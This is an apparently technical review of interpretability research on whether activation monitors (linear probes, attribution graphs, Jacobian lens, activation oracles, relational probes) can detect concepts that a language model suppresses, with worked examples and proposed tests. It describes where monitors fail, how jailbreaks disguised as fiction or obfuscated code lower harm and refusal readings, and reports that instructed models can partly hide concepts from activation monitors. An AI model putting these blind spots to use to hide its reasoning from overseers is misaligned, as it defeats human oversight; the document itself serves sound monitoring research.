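In psychology, the "white bear" effect is the tendency to think more about something after an instruction not to think about it. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a counterpart in language models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. They used 17 categories of concept, including weapons, self-harm and fraud, and 136 writing tasks. Each task came in five versions:

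| Version | Addition to "Describe an arctic environment." |
|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing |
| Mention | "Include white bear in the description." |
| Direct ban | "Do not mention white bear." |
| Indirect ban | A ban on mentioning "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" |
| Unrelated ban | "Do not mention flowers." |

For each concept, they trained a linear probe at every layer to separate sentences that express the concept from similar sentences that don't. For white bears, one positive example describes a polar bear near an ice shelf, and one negative example describes a seal beside a frozen shoreline. They then compared the probes' scores, which run from 0 to 1, across the five versions.

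A probe takes a single vector, but a prompt has one for every token. Ramnauth and Scassellati tried the last token's vector, the average vector over all tokens, and the average over tokens associated with the concept. The table gives mean scores at the layer where the direct ban's score most exceeded the absent version's.

| Tokens used | Layer | Absent | Mention | Direct ban | Indirect ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
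| Last token | 3 | 0.389 | 0.366 | 0.667 | 0.604 |
| All tokens | 1 | 0.160 | 0.761 | 0.792 | 0.664 |
| Concept tokens | 4 | 0.073 | 0.873 | 0.883 | 0.556 |

At the last token, the scores for both bans peaked within about the first four layers and then faded. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the model represents the forbidden concept while it parses the instruction, and that later layers weaken that representation. With the average over all tokens, the scores stayed high through almost the whole network. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not consistently find the strong form of the white bear effect, in which banning a concept makes it easier to decode than asking the model to include it.

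#### How much the wording explains

The early peak at the last token may mostly reflect how recently the prompt named the concept, because the direct ban ends with the concept's name while the mention version ends with "in the description". The mention scores support this reading, since at layer 3 a request to write about white bears scored slightly lower than a prompt that left them out.

The later fading is more informative. In the middle and later layers, the score stayed elevated for the mention version but fell for the bans. This is consistent with the model preparing to write about the concept only in the mention version, but it doesn't show what lowered the scores.

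Averaging over all tokens creates a different problem. Before a linear probe squashes its result into the range from 0 to 1, its score for an average vector is the average of its scores for the individual tokens:

$$w \cdot \bar x + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (w \cdot x_t + b)$$

Suppose a prompt has 12 tokens. Two of them name the concept and score 16 each, and the other ten score −2 each. The average is 1, which becomes a probe score of 0.73. If all 12 tokens scored −2, the probe score would be 0.12. The probe would still detect the concept if the model dropped it everywhere except at the tokens that name it.

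The scores at layer 0 suggest that the name accounts for most of the effect. Layer 0 is the model's input, before any attention or MLP block, so each vector depends only on its own token. With the average over concept tokens, the direct ban and the mention version both scored 0.802 there, compared with 0.219 for the absent version. The words "do not" also made little difference from layer 8 onwards, where the ban scored 0.02 to 0.07 lower than the mention version but about 0.6 higher than the absent version.

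Ramnauth and Scassellati included the indirect ban, which never names the concept, to rule out this explanation. They also tested it on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT, using the average over all tokens. In all three models, the indirect ban scored between the absent and mention versions. In Llama, the averages across layers were 0.138 for absent, 0.553 for the indirect ban and 0.772 for mention.

But the description in the indirect ban introduces related words, such as "mammal" and "arctic", and repeats "white". In Mistral, the gap between the indirect ban and the absent version was largest at layer 0 (0.526), where only the individual words can affect the score. The study had no control prompt asking the model to include a large white mammal, which would have shown whether the ban adds anything to the effect of the description.

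#### Attention and leakage

If a model keeps using a forbidden concept while it writes, its attention heads might keep attending to the concept's name. On average, the heads gave the name about 1.0% of their attention under the direct ban, slightly less than the 1.2% in the mention version. Some heads in the middle layers attended to the name more under the ban, with the largest increase, 6.8 percentage points, in head 4 of layer 14.

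That head also attended to the name 5.3 points more under the direct ban than under the unrelated ban, but this comparison used only seven pairs of prompts. The name's position may explain part of the difference from the mention version, because some heads attend more to recent tokens. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not intervene on the heads, so the results don't show whether this attention affects the response.

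*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) measured how individual attention heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct affect a forbidden word's score. Most of the model's more than 1,000 heads had almost no effect. A few raised or lowered the score by as much as 4, which changes the word's odds by a factor of about 55. So at least some of the components that suppress a forbidden word are few enough to locate.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also checked whether forbidden concepts leak into the text. They measured how close in meaning each output was to the concept, and how often it named the concept outright:

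| Version | Similarity to the concept | Outputs naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.275 | 10.0% |
| Unrelated ban | 0.299 | 12.3% |
| Direct ban | 0.284 | 0% |
| Indirect ban | 0.282 | 0% |
| Mention | 0.395 | 48.3% |

In matched comparisons, the direct ban raised similarity by 0.012 over the absent version. For example, when the ban covered self-harm, models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. Ramnauth and Scassellati take this as evidence that the forbidden concept still influences the response.

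The result for the unrelated ban undermines that conclusion. Telling the model not to mention flowers raised similarity to the original concept by 0.024, twice as much as banning the concept itself did. Any prohibition may shift the text this way.

The zeros in the last column also need care because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that named the forbidden concept from their analysis of the bans. The direct ban has 375 outputs, compared with 408 for the absent version. If all 33 missing outputs were excluded for naming the concept, the model named it about 8% of the time despite the ban. The exclusion would also have lowered the similarity scores for the two bans, so the comparison between absent and unrelated, which had no exclusions, is fairer.

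The study therefore shows that forbidden concepts are decodable, but the prompts' wording could explain most of the result. Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that they did not establish what role the representations play in the output. By contrast, *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simple tasks, models instructed to suppress a concept can often hide it from activation monitors, though imperfectly.

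### Concepts the prompt never names

Other experiments come closer to separating use from mention. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how small changes in the residual stream affect the final layer at the same token and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand text samples:

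$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the final vector into token scores. The top words in the list are those the activation tends to make the model write, immediately or later.

In one experiment, Claude models copied an unrelated sentence while the prompt told them what to do with a concept. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens only to the copied words, to avoid averaging over tokens that name the concept. Without any instruction, the concept almost never reached the top of the list. It did on most trials when the prompt merely mentioned it, and about as often when the prompt told the model not to think about it. It did much less often when the prompt said the concept was irrelevant. A mention can therefore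 affect activations far from the concept's name, and whether an instruction reduces this effect depends on its phrasing.

To test causal activity, Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it. One describes a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They then asked the model either to name the country or to name a country that the sentence does *not* describe. They kept 63 items on which the model reliably did both, and ablated the implied concept's direction at one of two depths:

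| Depth of ablation | Asked to name the concept | Asked to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 38–54% of the way through | Almost no change | Failures rise about fivefold |
| 75–92% of the way through | Names it less often | Fails even less often |

The later representation seems to promote the word. The earlier one helps the model avoid it, much as the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 suppresses a word that earlier layers have predicted. Gurnee and colleagues selected items that the model got right, so any disturbance could cause some increase in failures. But a disturbance of the same size along another concept's direction had a much smaller effect. Here the concept could be decoded and affected the model's behavior, though the prompt never named it.

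Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, ruled out mention of the concept in another way, by fine-tuning copies of four open models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever using it. They then described the copies' activations with natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words. Other researchers had trained these autoencoders on the original models.

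Four of the prompts asked for the secret without containing any of the three words. At the positions where all the copies of a model received identical text, the descriptions named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. The difference has to come from what each copy learned in fine-tuning. Torrielli and colleagues did not ablate the representation of the word, so the experiment shows that the word can be decoded where the text doesn't mention it, but not that its representation has a causal effect.

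A concept can be readable in a model's activations without affecting its output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often when the model had to continue the passage as when it had to name the language. Replacing the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one changed the model's answer about the language, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. A monitor that detected "Spanish" in both tasks would be right about the activations, but the representation it detected affected only the answer about the language.

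### What each monitor reads

Whether a monitor can decode a suppressed concept depends on the tool as well as the concept. The table shows what four kinds of monitor would read when a feature loses its influence in each of the ways described earlier.

| Mechanism | Single dictionary feature | Attribution graph | Linear probe | Tool that describes activations in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held below threshold | Low or zero | Feature missing if zero; suppressors may be missing too | Low for what the feature would have written; possibly high for what drives it | May name the drivers or suppressors |
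| Cancellation | Normal | Feature present, with weak effects on later ones | High before the cancelling component, low after it | May name the concept if the tool's layer comes before the cancellation |
| Competition for attention | Low or zero | Feature missing if zero, with no sign of suppression | High at the source token, low where the information should have arrived | May name the concept at the source token |
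| Outvoted at the output | Normal | Feature present alongside stronger competitors | Normal | May name the concept without showing that it loses |

A single dictionary feature gives the least information, because neither a zero nor a normal reading identifies the mechanism.

#### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how a model arrived at a particular next token. Its nodes are the input tokens, active features, reconstruction errors and candidate outputs, and each connection shows how much one node contributes to another. Ameisen and colleagues state that their graphs can't by default explain why a feature is inactive, "because they only display active features".

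Pruning may hide the suppressors too. To make a graph readable, Ameisen and colleagues delete the nodes with the least influence on the output, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. A suppressor might matter only because it keeps one feature at zero. That feature isn't in the graph, so the suppressor has no path to the output and pruning would delete it.

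Researchers can also study the fixed weights between features, which don't depend on a prompt. Many of these weights reflect interference between unrelated features. One way to filter them out is to keep only the connections between features that are active together, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that this would discard cases where one feature consistently prevents another from activating. The filter would be most likely to remove the strongest suppression, because those features are rarely active together.

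Cancellation can be hard to see even when the feature is in the graph. The connection between two features adds up every direct route between them, including those through attention heads. If a head removes most of what a feature wrote, the graph may show a weak connection without showing the head's negative contribution separately.

Some attribution graphs also fail to show what activates a feature. In the graph for a disguised malware request, which the model refused, almost all the nodes at the disguised words were reconstruction errors. Ameisen and colleagues could see active refusal features but could not trace what had activated them.

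#### Linear probes

A linear probe reads a direction in the residual stream, so it can detect evidence that a dictionary sets to zero. Whether it does depends on the direction. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and a feature reads only the first:

| | Written by drivers | Written by suppressor | Total | Feature's net input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held down | (5, 0) | (−4, 4) | (1, 4) | 1 |
| Too little drive | (1, 0) | None | (1, 0) | 1 |

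A probe on the first dimension gives 1 in both cases. A probe on the second gives 4 when the suppressor is active and 0 when it isn't, because the suppressor also writes to that dimension. If the suppressor had written (−4, 0), the totals would be identical, and no probe at that layer could distinguish the cases. A probe placed after the drivers but before the suppressor could still distinguish them.

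The deployed probes described earlier target harmful use rather than refusal. If a jailbreak suppresses refusal features but leaves the evidence of harm intact, these probes may still detect the harmful use.

#### Tools that describe activations in words

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares natural language autoencoders with two other tools that produce text from activations, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens applies the model's final conversion step to an earlier activation and lists the highest-scoring tokens. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model that answers questions about activations.

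These tools don't need to be told which concept to look for, but they can leave out concepts that are present. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that activations reconstructed from their descriptions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the original activations. Their autoencoders read one layer at one token, so a description can miss a concept that is present in an earlier layer or elsewhere in the text. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that a concept can be in an activation even if the oracle does not describe it.

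The Jacobian lens has a similar limitation. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared near the top of the lens output. Numbers did appear there when Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude how long a line was. Claude had used information about line length in both cases.

False positives are also a problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, note that current oracles hallucinate and give vague answers. They also describe "text inversion", where an oracle can answer by reconstructing the input text. This makes it hard to tell whether the oracle has learned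 anything about the model's own processing.

Researchers can causally test a description of a model's activations. In one case, a description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones and converted both versions back into activations. Steering the model along the difference between the two succeeded about half the time, most often producing "mouse" or "house". This supports the claim that the plan influenced what the model wrote, but a monitor that only reads the description does not run this test.

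### Whether the information is readable elsewhere

The main reply to the worry about suppression is that it removes information from one place but leaves it in others. This must be true in principle, because a model's activations follow from its weights and the text it has received, so anyone with both could rerun the model and compute how strongly each feature was driven and suppressed. Suppression therefore cannot hide a concept from every possible reader, but it could still hide one from a monitor that cannot find the information or interpret it correctly.

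#### Earlier layers

When a later component cancels the evidence for a concept, that evidence is still present in the earlier layers. In the avoidance experiment, the implied concept was causally active around the middle of the network even when the model then output something else. A monitor at that depth could have detected the concept even though it was missing from the output.

But a monitor that reads much earlier layers is more like a text classifier. In the white bear study, the layer-0 scores were identical whether the prompt requested or prohibited the concept. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing to what a language model could learn from the input text alone.

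Monitoring early layers also has the same weaknesses as classifying text. Chua and colleagues' semantic rewrites had negative harm readings in the first few layers because the requests resembled harmless ones. To detect jailbreaks like these, a monitor has to use evidence from later layers, where other features have had more opportunity to suppress it.

#### Other tokens

A concept that is missing at one token may be easy to read at the next. Gurnee and colleagues told a model to think about citrus fruits and an arithmetic problem while copying a sentence. Fruit words appeared in the lens at "ook" (part of "crookedly"), and the answer to the problem appeared at "on".

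A concept and a computed answer rarely appeared together in the lens's top ten words for a token. When one was there, the other was too only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a shuffled control. Two ordinary concepts appeared together 46% of the time, close to their control rate of 53%. The computed answer still reached the top five somewhere in the response on 72% of trials, down from 95% when computing it was the only task. A monitor that checked only one token could miss content that a monitor of the whole response would find. The experiment did not test whether either representation suppressed the other.

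Reading every token can take a lot of compute, since Torrielli and colleagues' descriptions averaged about 130 generated tokens for each activation. But on three of the four datasets they studied, reading 5% of positions kept 95.8% of the success rate of reading them all. They chose positions mainly by where they fell in the conversation, such as in the user's message or the chat template. This works when the relevant evidence tends to appear in predictable places, which they learned from examples of the same threats.

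Reading later tokens can also help, because in some jailbroken models harm recognition returns once the answer begins. A monitor that relies on this would have to interrupt the response after it has started.

#### The suppressors

A feature has to be active to suppress another, so a monitor can read the suppressor directly. But suppressors may also be active for harmless reasons. If features for fiction suppress refusal, as Swain and Dutta suggest, they will also be active on ordinary stories. If 1,000 requests involve fiction and 10 of them hide a harmful request, a monitor that reads only the fiction features would flag all 1,000 to catch the 10.

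The features that drive a suppressed concept can be ambiguous too. Features for weapons may be active on a history question as well as on a request for instructions, so a monitor would need evidence that something called for refusal and that something else prevented it.

Even when the evidence is present, a probe must be trained to use it. In Jayabahu's game, a probe trained only on honest trials misclassified nearly every deceptive trial, while a probe trained on both honest and deceptive trials classified them correctly from the same activations. The "read elsewhere" reply is therefore a good argument that monitors can recover suppressed information, but it doesn't show that existing monitors do.

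### What a silent feature leaves unexplained

A further objection is that a silent feature computes nothing, so there may seem to be no hidden computation for a monitor to miss.

This is correct about the feature itself, but the reading doesn't show why the feature is inactive, which can help explain what the model does. When Claude 3.5 Haiku attributed the wrong paper to Andrej Karpathy, the active features could help explain why it named that paper, but they could not fully explain why it didn't decline to answer. Ameisen and colleagues argue that explaining such an error requires finding what kept the "can't answer" features inactive.

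A refusal feature that reads zero during a jailbreak also contains no hidden activity, whether other features suppress it or it receives too little input to activate. The relevant activity is in the features that drive and suppress it, so a monitor that reads only the refusal feature cannot measure the balance between them.

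## Relational probes and how to test them

Because a relational probe compares two or more features, it could in principle measure the balance between what drives a feature and what suppresses it. Researchers have tried several kinds of relational probe on safety tasks. These probes clearly beat linear ones when the target is a relationship between two readings, but on the main test of ordinary harmful-prompt detection they gain at most about 1.5 points out of 100. None of the safety tests used features known to be suppressed, so whether relational probes can detect such features is still an open question.

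### Kinds of relational probe

Suppose one probe gives a harm reading $h$ and another gives a refusal reading $r$. The simplest relational probe subtracts one from the other:

$$s = h - r$$

The score is high when harm is present and refusal is missing. But if both readings are weighted sums of the same activations, their difference is one too:

$$(w_h \cdot x + b_h) - (w_r \cdot x + b_r) = (w_h - w_r) \cdot x + (b_h - b_r)$$

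An ordinary linear probe could learn these weights directly. Taking the difference between two readings can improve on that probe only if the readings come from different layers or tokens, or if one of them first passes through a threshold, as a dictionary feature does.

A product term lets the effect of one reading depend on the other:

$$s = b + w_1 h + w_2 r + w_3\, h r$$

If $w_3$ is negative, for example, harm raises the score less when refusal is also present.

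Both of these probes need a designer to choose the two readings. A probe that considers all pairs of activations needs a weight for every product $x_i x_j$, and the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 activations, which makes 14.4 million pairs. A low-rank model needs far fewer weights:

$$s = b + w \cdot x + \sum_{k=1}^{R} \lambda_k\, (u_k \cdot x)^2$$

Squaring $u_k \cdot x$ multiplies every activation by every other, so each term covers all the pairs with a single vector of weights. With $R = 64$, the squared terms have about 344,000 weights. The pairwise refusal model that Prakash and colleagues trained saves weights similarly, by giving each feature a short vector. With 5 numbers per vector, different features got nearly identical vectors, and 50 numbers worked only slightly better than 20.

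A more direct approach compares a feature's drive with its actual activity. For a feature $f$ with drive $D_f$, threshold $\theta$ and activation $a_f$, the gap is

$$g_f = T_\theta(D_f) - a_f, \qquad T_\theta(y) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } y > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the earlier example, features A and B both read zero. A has a drive of 5 and a threshold of 2, so its gap is 5. B has a drive of 1, so its gap is 0. Computing the gap requires a transcoder, which separates a feature's positive inputs from its negative ones. Swain and Dutta's score has a similar purpose, but its first term is the net input, which suppression has already lowered.

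An intervention probe checks the same thing by experiment. It ablates a set $S$ of suspected suppressors, reruns the later layers and measures what wakes:

$$m_f(S) = a_f(\text{after ablating } S) - a_f(\text{before})$$

This gives 5 for A and 0 for B. Unlike the gap, the result includes any changes in attention that the ablation causes. An intervention probe reruns part of the model for each prompt, so a developer would probably use it only on prompts that a less compute-intensive monitor had already flagged.

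### What two readings can separate

Let harm and refusal each be either 0 or 1. There are four possible combinations:

| Harm $h$ | Refusal $r$ | Situation | $h - r$ | $h + r - 2hr$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Harmless request, no refusal | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Harmful request, no refusal | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Harmless request, refusal | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Harmful request, refusal | 0 | 0 |

To flag only harmful requests without a refusal, the weighted sum $h - r$ is enough, with a cut-off of 0.5.

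Suppose the monitor should flag every mismatch, meaning (1,0) and (0,1) but neither (0,0) nor (1,1). No weighted sum $ah + br$ with a cut-off $c$ can do this. Flagging (1,0) requires $a > c$, and flagging (0,1) requires $b > c$, so $a + b > 2c$. Leaving (0,0) unflagged requires $c \geq 0$, so $2c \geq c$. The score for (1,1), which is $a + b$, is therefore above the cut-off, and the monitor flags it by mistake. Adding a product term solves the problem, as the last column shows.

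Both scores miss an attack that lowers both readings, because the prompt then looks like a harmless request that the model is about to answer. The code-obfuscated prompts that Chua and colleagues studied came close to lowering both readings before the response began. The mismatch score also flags refusals of harmless requests. If a model refuses 1% of 100,000 harmless requests, that adds 1,000 flags unrelated to any attack.

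A suppressed feature fits the simpler pattern. Its drive is present but its activity is missing, which is (1,0) again, so a weighted sum of the two quantities can detect it. A linear probe might therefore be enough, without product terms, if it has access to both quantities or to activations from which it can reconstruct them, though measuring drive is the hard part.

Multiplying two readings is useful when they vary in strength and only certain combinations matter. Suppose the harm and fiction readings are (0, 0) for an everyday question, (5, 0) for an open harmful request, (0, 10) for an ordinary story, and (3, 3) for a harmful request disguised as a story. The disguised request lies inside the triangle formed by the other three points, so no straight line can separate it from all of them, but the product of the readings is 9 for the disguised request and 0 for the others. If the monitor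 may also flag open requests, the harm reading alone is enough.

### Measured gains over linear probes

In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) extended the low-rank formula to products of up to five activations. They trained their probes on WildGuardMix, a public collection of about 87,000 training prompts labelled harmful or harmless, many of them written to deceive safety systems. The table gives F1 scores on the test prompts, where 100 is perfect. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts a probe catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

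| Model | Linear | Pairs only | Small neural network | Products of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B (base) | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (base) | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The full polynomial beats the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points. The gain for Qwen was 1.85 points on prompts set aside from the training collection, but nearly all of it disappeared on the test set. The more flexible probe evidently learned some patterns specific to the training collection.

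Gains were larger than average for some kinds of harm. In Gemma, accuracy rose by almost 10 percentage points on requests for private information about individuals and on requests involving social stereotypes. Oldfield and colleagues also tested the Gemma probes, without retraining them, on ToxicChat, a collection of conversations with real users. The polynomial probe caught 82.2% of toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 8.0% of the others, whereas the linear probe caught 78.7% and wrongly flagged 12.5%. This is the study's best evidence for going beyond linear probes, because the polynomial probe did better on both measures. However, a false-positive rate of 8% is still far too high for a monitor that screens all traffic.

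Extra computation is not the main obstacle. The polynomial probe's terms can be computed one after another, so it can stop early on clear cases. When Oldfield and colleagues ran it this way, it often performed as well as the full version while using only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe.

However, the fitted pairs provide little evidence about suppression. For a request for weapons instructions, the linear and pairwise terms gave a total score of 18.11, and the neuron pairs that Oldfield and colleagues single out for raising it contributed 0.005 each. A score spread so thinly doesn't identify one concept that suppresses another.

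#### When the target is a relationship

Products help more when the target is a mismatch like the one in the worked example. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-7B 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts, each under two system prompts, one that required strict safety and one that asked only for helpfulness. They trained one probe to score risk from the prompt and another to score refusal from the response. A third classifier had to detect harmful compliance or needless refusal from these two scores alone.

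| Classifier on the two scores | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.906 | 0.863–0.946 |
| Rank-1 product | 0.976 | 0.959–0.989 |
| All squares and products | 0.974 | 0.956–0.988 |

The weighted sum does surprisingly well on a task it cannot solve exactly, probably because one kind of mismatch was much more common than the other. With exact 0-or-1 readings, $h - r$ ranks every harmful compliance above every correct response, and every needless refusal below every correct response. Its AUROC then equals the share of mismatches that are harmful compliance, so it would be about 0.9 if nine in ten mismatches were harmful compliance.

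The underlying probes were nearly perfect, with AUROCs of 0.999 for risk and 0.992 for refusal, so the only difficulty was combining their readings. In a jailbreak, the readings themselves may be wrong. The refusal probe also read the response, where a refusal is usually visible in the text. The result shows that products can combine accurate readings, but it doesn't test whether they can recover a suppressed one.

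#### Raw activations or trained readings

Lee and Kondor found that a rank-1 pairwise part worked as well as the full quadratic, but Oldfield and colleagues found that rank 1 often failed to improve on a linear probe, and they recommend a rank of at least about 32. The results probably differ because Lee and Kondor started from two scores, while Oldfield and colleagues started from thousands of raw activations.

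Another of Lee and Kondor's experiments supports this explanation. They trained classifiers to judge whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using 30 probe scores for each word. On the largest of three small models, a weighted sum of the 60 scores had an AUROC of 0.755, a full quadratic had 0.872, and a rank-1 product had 0.955. The full quadratic fitted its training data almost perfectly, so it had overfitted. Classifiers that used the raw activations scored 20 to 32 points lower than the rank-1 product. For suppression, this suggests training good probes for harm, refusal and fiction first, and then combining their scores. The combined probe will miss any suppressed concept that has no probe of its own.

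A linear probe on the full activations may also succeed where a weighted sum of two readings fails, because the model may have already computed the combination. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studied small networks that compute whether two features are both active. A linear readout from the same neurons could also recover whether exactly one was active. Its largest weight was about 13, compared with 4 for reading a single feature, and common training penalties discourage large weights. A fair linear baseline therefore needs both the full activations and a carefully chosen penalty. Moustafa and colleagues found that using products of activations did not consistently improve lie detection.

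#### Measuring interactions by ablation

Fitted products describe associations between activations and labels. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured interactions causally instead. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active dictionary features at one layer and token, removed different subsets of them, and recorded a measure $g$ of the model's behaviour. The interaction between features $i$ and $j$ is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't explain:

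$$\Delta_{ij} = g(\text{both}) - g(i \text{ only}) - g(j \text{ only}) + g(\text{neither})$$

Across 18 combinations of model and task, adding up individual effects ranked new subsets by their effect in nearly the true order, with an average correlation of 0.978. Including pairs improved the ranking in all 18 cases and raised the average correlation to 0.996. Pairs helped much more when Ma and colleagues combined features to steer a model on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, where the correlation rose from 0.587 to 0.779.

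These results weaken the case for pairwise models of active features on simple tasks such as copying and subject-verb agreement. They say little about held-down features, which are never among the 16 most active. A negative interaction would also be hard to interpret. Suppose $g$ measures refusal:

| Case | Neither | $i$ only | $j$ only | Both | $\Delta_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $i$ and $j$ can each cause refusal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
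| $i$ causes refusal, $j$ blocks it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The interaction is −1 in both cases, but only the second involves a feature that works against refusal. Here, a researcher can distinguish the cases by the separate effects of $i$ and $j$. In a large model with many overlapping causes, they would also have to measure what happens to the features that lie between $i$ or $j$ and the output.

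### Finding the pairs

A probe that compares two features needs someone to choose them. A dictionary of 16,384 features contains

$$\frac{16{,}384 \times 16{,}383}{2} \approx 134 \text{ million}$$

pairs, and twice as many possible directions of influence. That is for a single layer. The 425,984 transcoder features that Swain and Dutta used for Gemma-2-2B form about 91 billion pairs. Even if a statistical test were wrong only once in a thousand times, it would pick out 134,000 unrelated pairs from the smaller dictionary.

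Keeping only pairs that are active together would shorten the list but, as Ameisen and colleagues warned, would discard the strongest suppression. Searching instead for pairs that never co-occur would, for rare features, mostly find pairs that are exclusive by chance. If two unrelated features are each active on 1% of prompts, they should coincide about once in 10,000 prompts, and there is a 37% chance that they won't coincide at all in a sample of that size.

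A better statistical filter accounts for the other features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) fits a model in which each feature's state $s_i$ is 1 when it is active and −1 when it is not:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i b_i s_i\Big)$$

The terms $b_i$ account for how common each feature is, and $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly two features go together after controlling for the others. If two features exclude each other only because of a third, $J_{ij}$ should be close to zero. A negative value is still weak evidence of suppression. According to the study, negative values should appear where several overlapping features represent one concept, which is a property of the dictionary. $J_{ij}$ is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which feature suppresses which.

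#### Contrasting prompts

Ameisen and colleagues found Claude's suppressed "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about known and unknown names. For jailbreaks, researchers could compare an openly harmful request with a disguised version of it. Features active only on the open version may be suppressed on the disguised one, and the features active only on the disguised version are candidate suppressors.

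This leaves far fewer pairs to test. If about 100 features are active at a token in each version, there are at most 200 features to consider, which form 19,900 pairs. But the method depends on a good contrast, and it misses any feature that other features suppress in both versions. The two versions also differ in wording, so many features will change for reasons unrelated to suppression.

#### One ablation away

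Ameisen and colleagues suggested a "one ablation away" search, in which a researcher would ablate each active feature in turn and record which inactive features become active. With 100 active features, this takes 100 partial reruns per token, regardless of the dictionary's size. The search needs no contrasting prompt and could find a feature that is inactive on every ordinary input.

Ablating one feature at a time would miss features with several suppressors. Suppose a feature has a drive of 5 and a threshold of 2, and two other features each subtract 4. Ablating one suppressor leaves a net input of 1, which is below the threshold, so the feature stays inactive. Testing every pair of 100 active features would take 4,950 reruns. A transcoder can instead estimate the drive gap for every inactive feature from a single run. Researchers could then rank the inactive features by drive gap and ablate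 all the suppressors of the few with the largest gaps.

Pairs are also only as stable as the features that define them. Lee and Kondor fitted a probe on 50 selected products of individual coordinates, then expressed the same information in other coordinates and refitted the probe on the same 50 positions. Its predictions were far worse than always guessing the average, although a full quadratic probe, which uses every product, could be converted exactly. A pair found in one dictionary may therefore have no counterpart in another, and a monitor built on it would need checking each time the dictionary changed.

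### A test with known suppression

In ordinary models, nobody knows for certain which features are suppressed by others, so a probe's errors are hard to count. Researchers could avoid this problem by building known suppression into a model.

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) did this with a small network that compresses 16 inputs into 4 numbers and then reconstructs them. In 100 versions of the network, two inputs, A and B, occupied opposite ends of one direction. Further training then suppressed the output for B while the compression step stayed fixed. The AUROC for detecting B from its output fell to 0.505, close to chance. Restoring a single bias to its earlier value raised the AUROC to 0.815, and the output then detected 35.5% of inputs containing B at a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

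A second intervention shows how such a test can mislead. Samanta and colleagues replaced B's negative scores with their absolute values. The output for B increased, which would look like a recovery in a test that used only inputs containing B. But the output increased even more when B was absent, and the AUROC was 0.159. Intervention probes need the same check. Ablating a suspected suppressor has to activate the target only on prompts where the target should be active.

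Training caused the suppression in this network, whereas in mutual suppression other features reduce a feature's activity during a single run. To reproduce mutual suppression in a language model, a laboratory could add a few neurons to a middle layer. These neurons would read the direction of a chosen suppressor, such as a fiction feature, and write against the direction that a later safety feature reads. The researchers would then know on every prompt whether the safety feature was suppressed, and by how much. As a control, they could use a second copy of the model whose added neurons write the same amount in an unrelated direction.

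#### Matched cases

The test set should cross the presence of drive with the presence of the suppressor:

| Drive towards the safety feature | Suppressor | Safety feature's reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | Zero | Ordinary question |
| Absent | Present | Zero | Ordinary story |
| Present | Absent | High | Openly harmful request |
| Present | Present | Zero | Harmful request in a story |

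The safety feature is zero in three of the four rows, and the probe has to pick out the last row. If the test included no ordinary stories, the probe could succeed just by detecting fiction. The researchers could also adjust the strength of the planted connection so that the held-down and undriven cases have the same net input. The target feature's own input would then no longer distinguish them.

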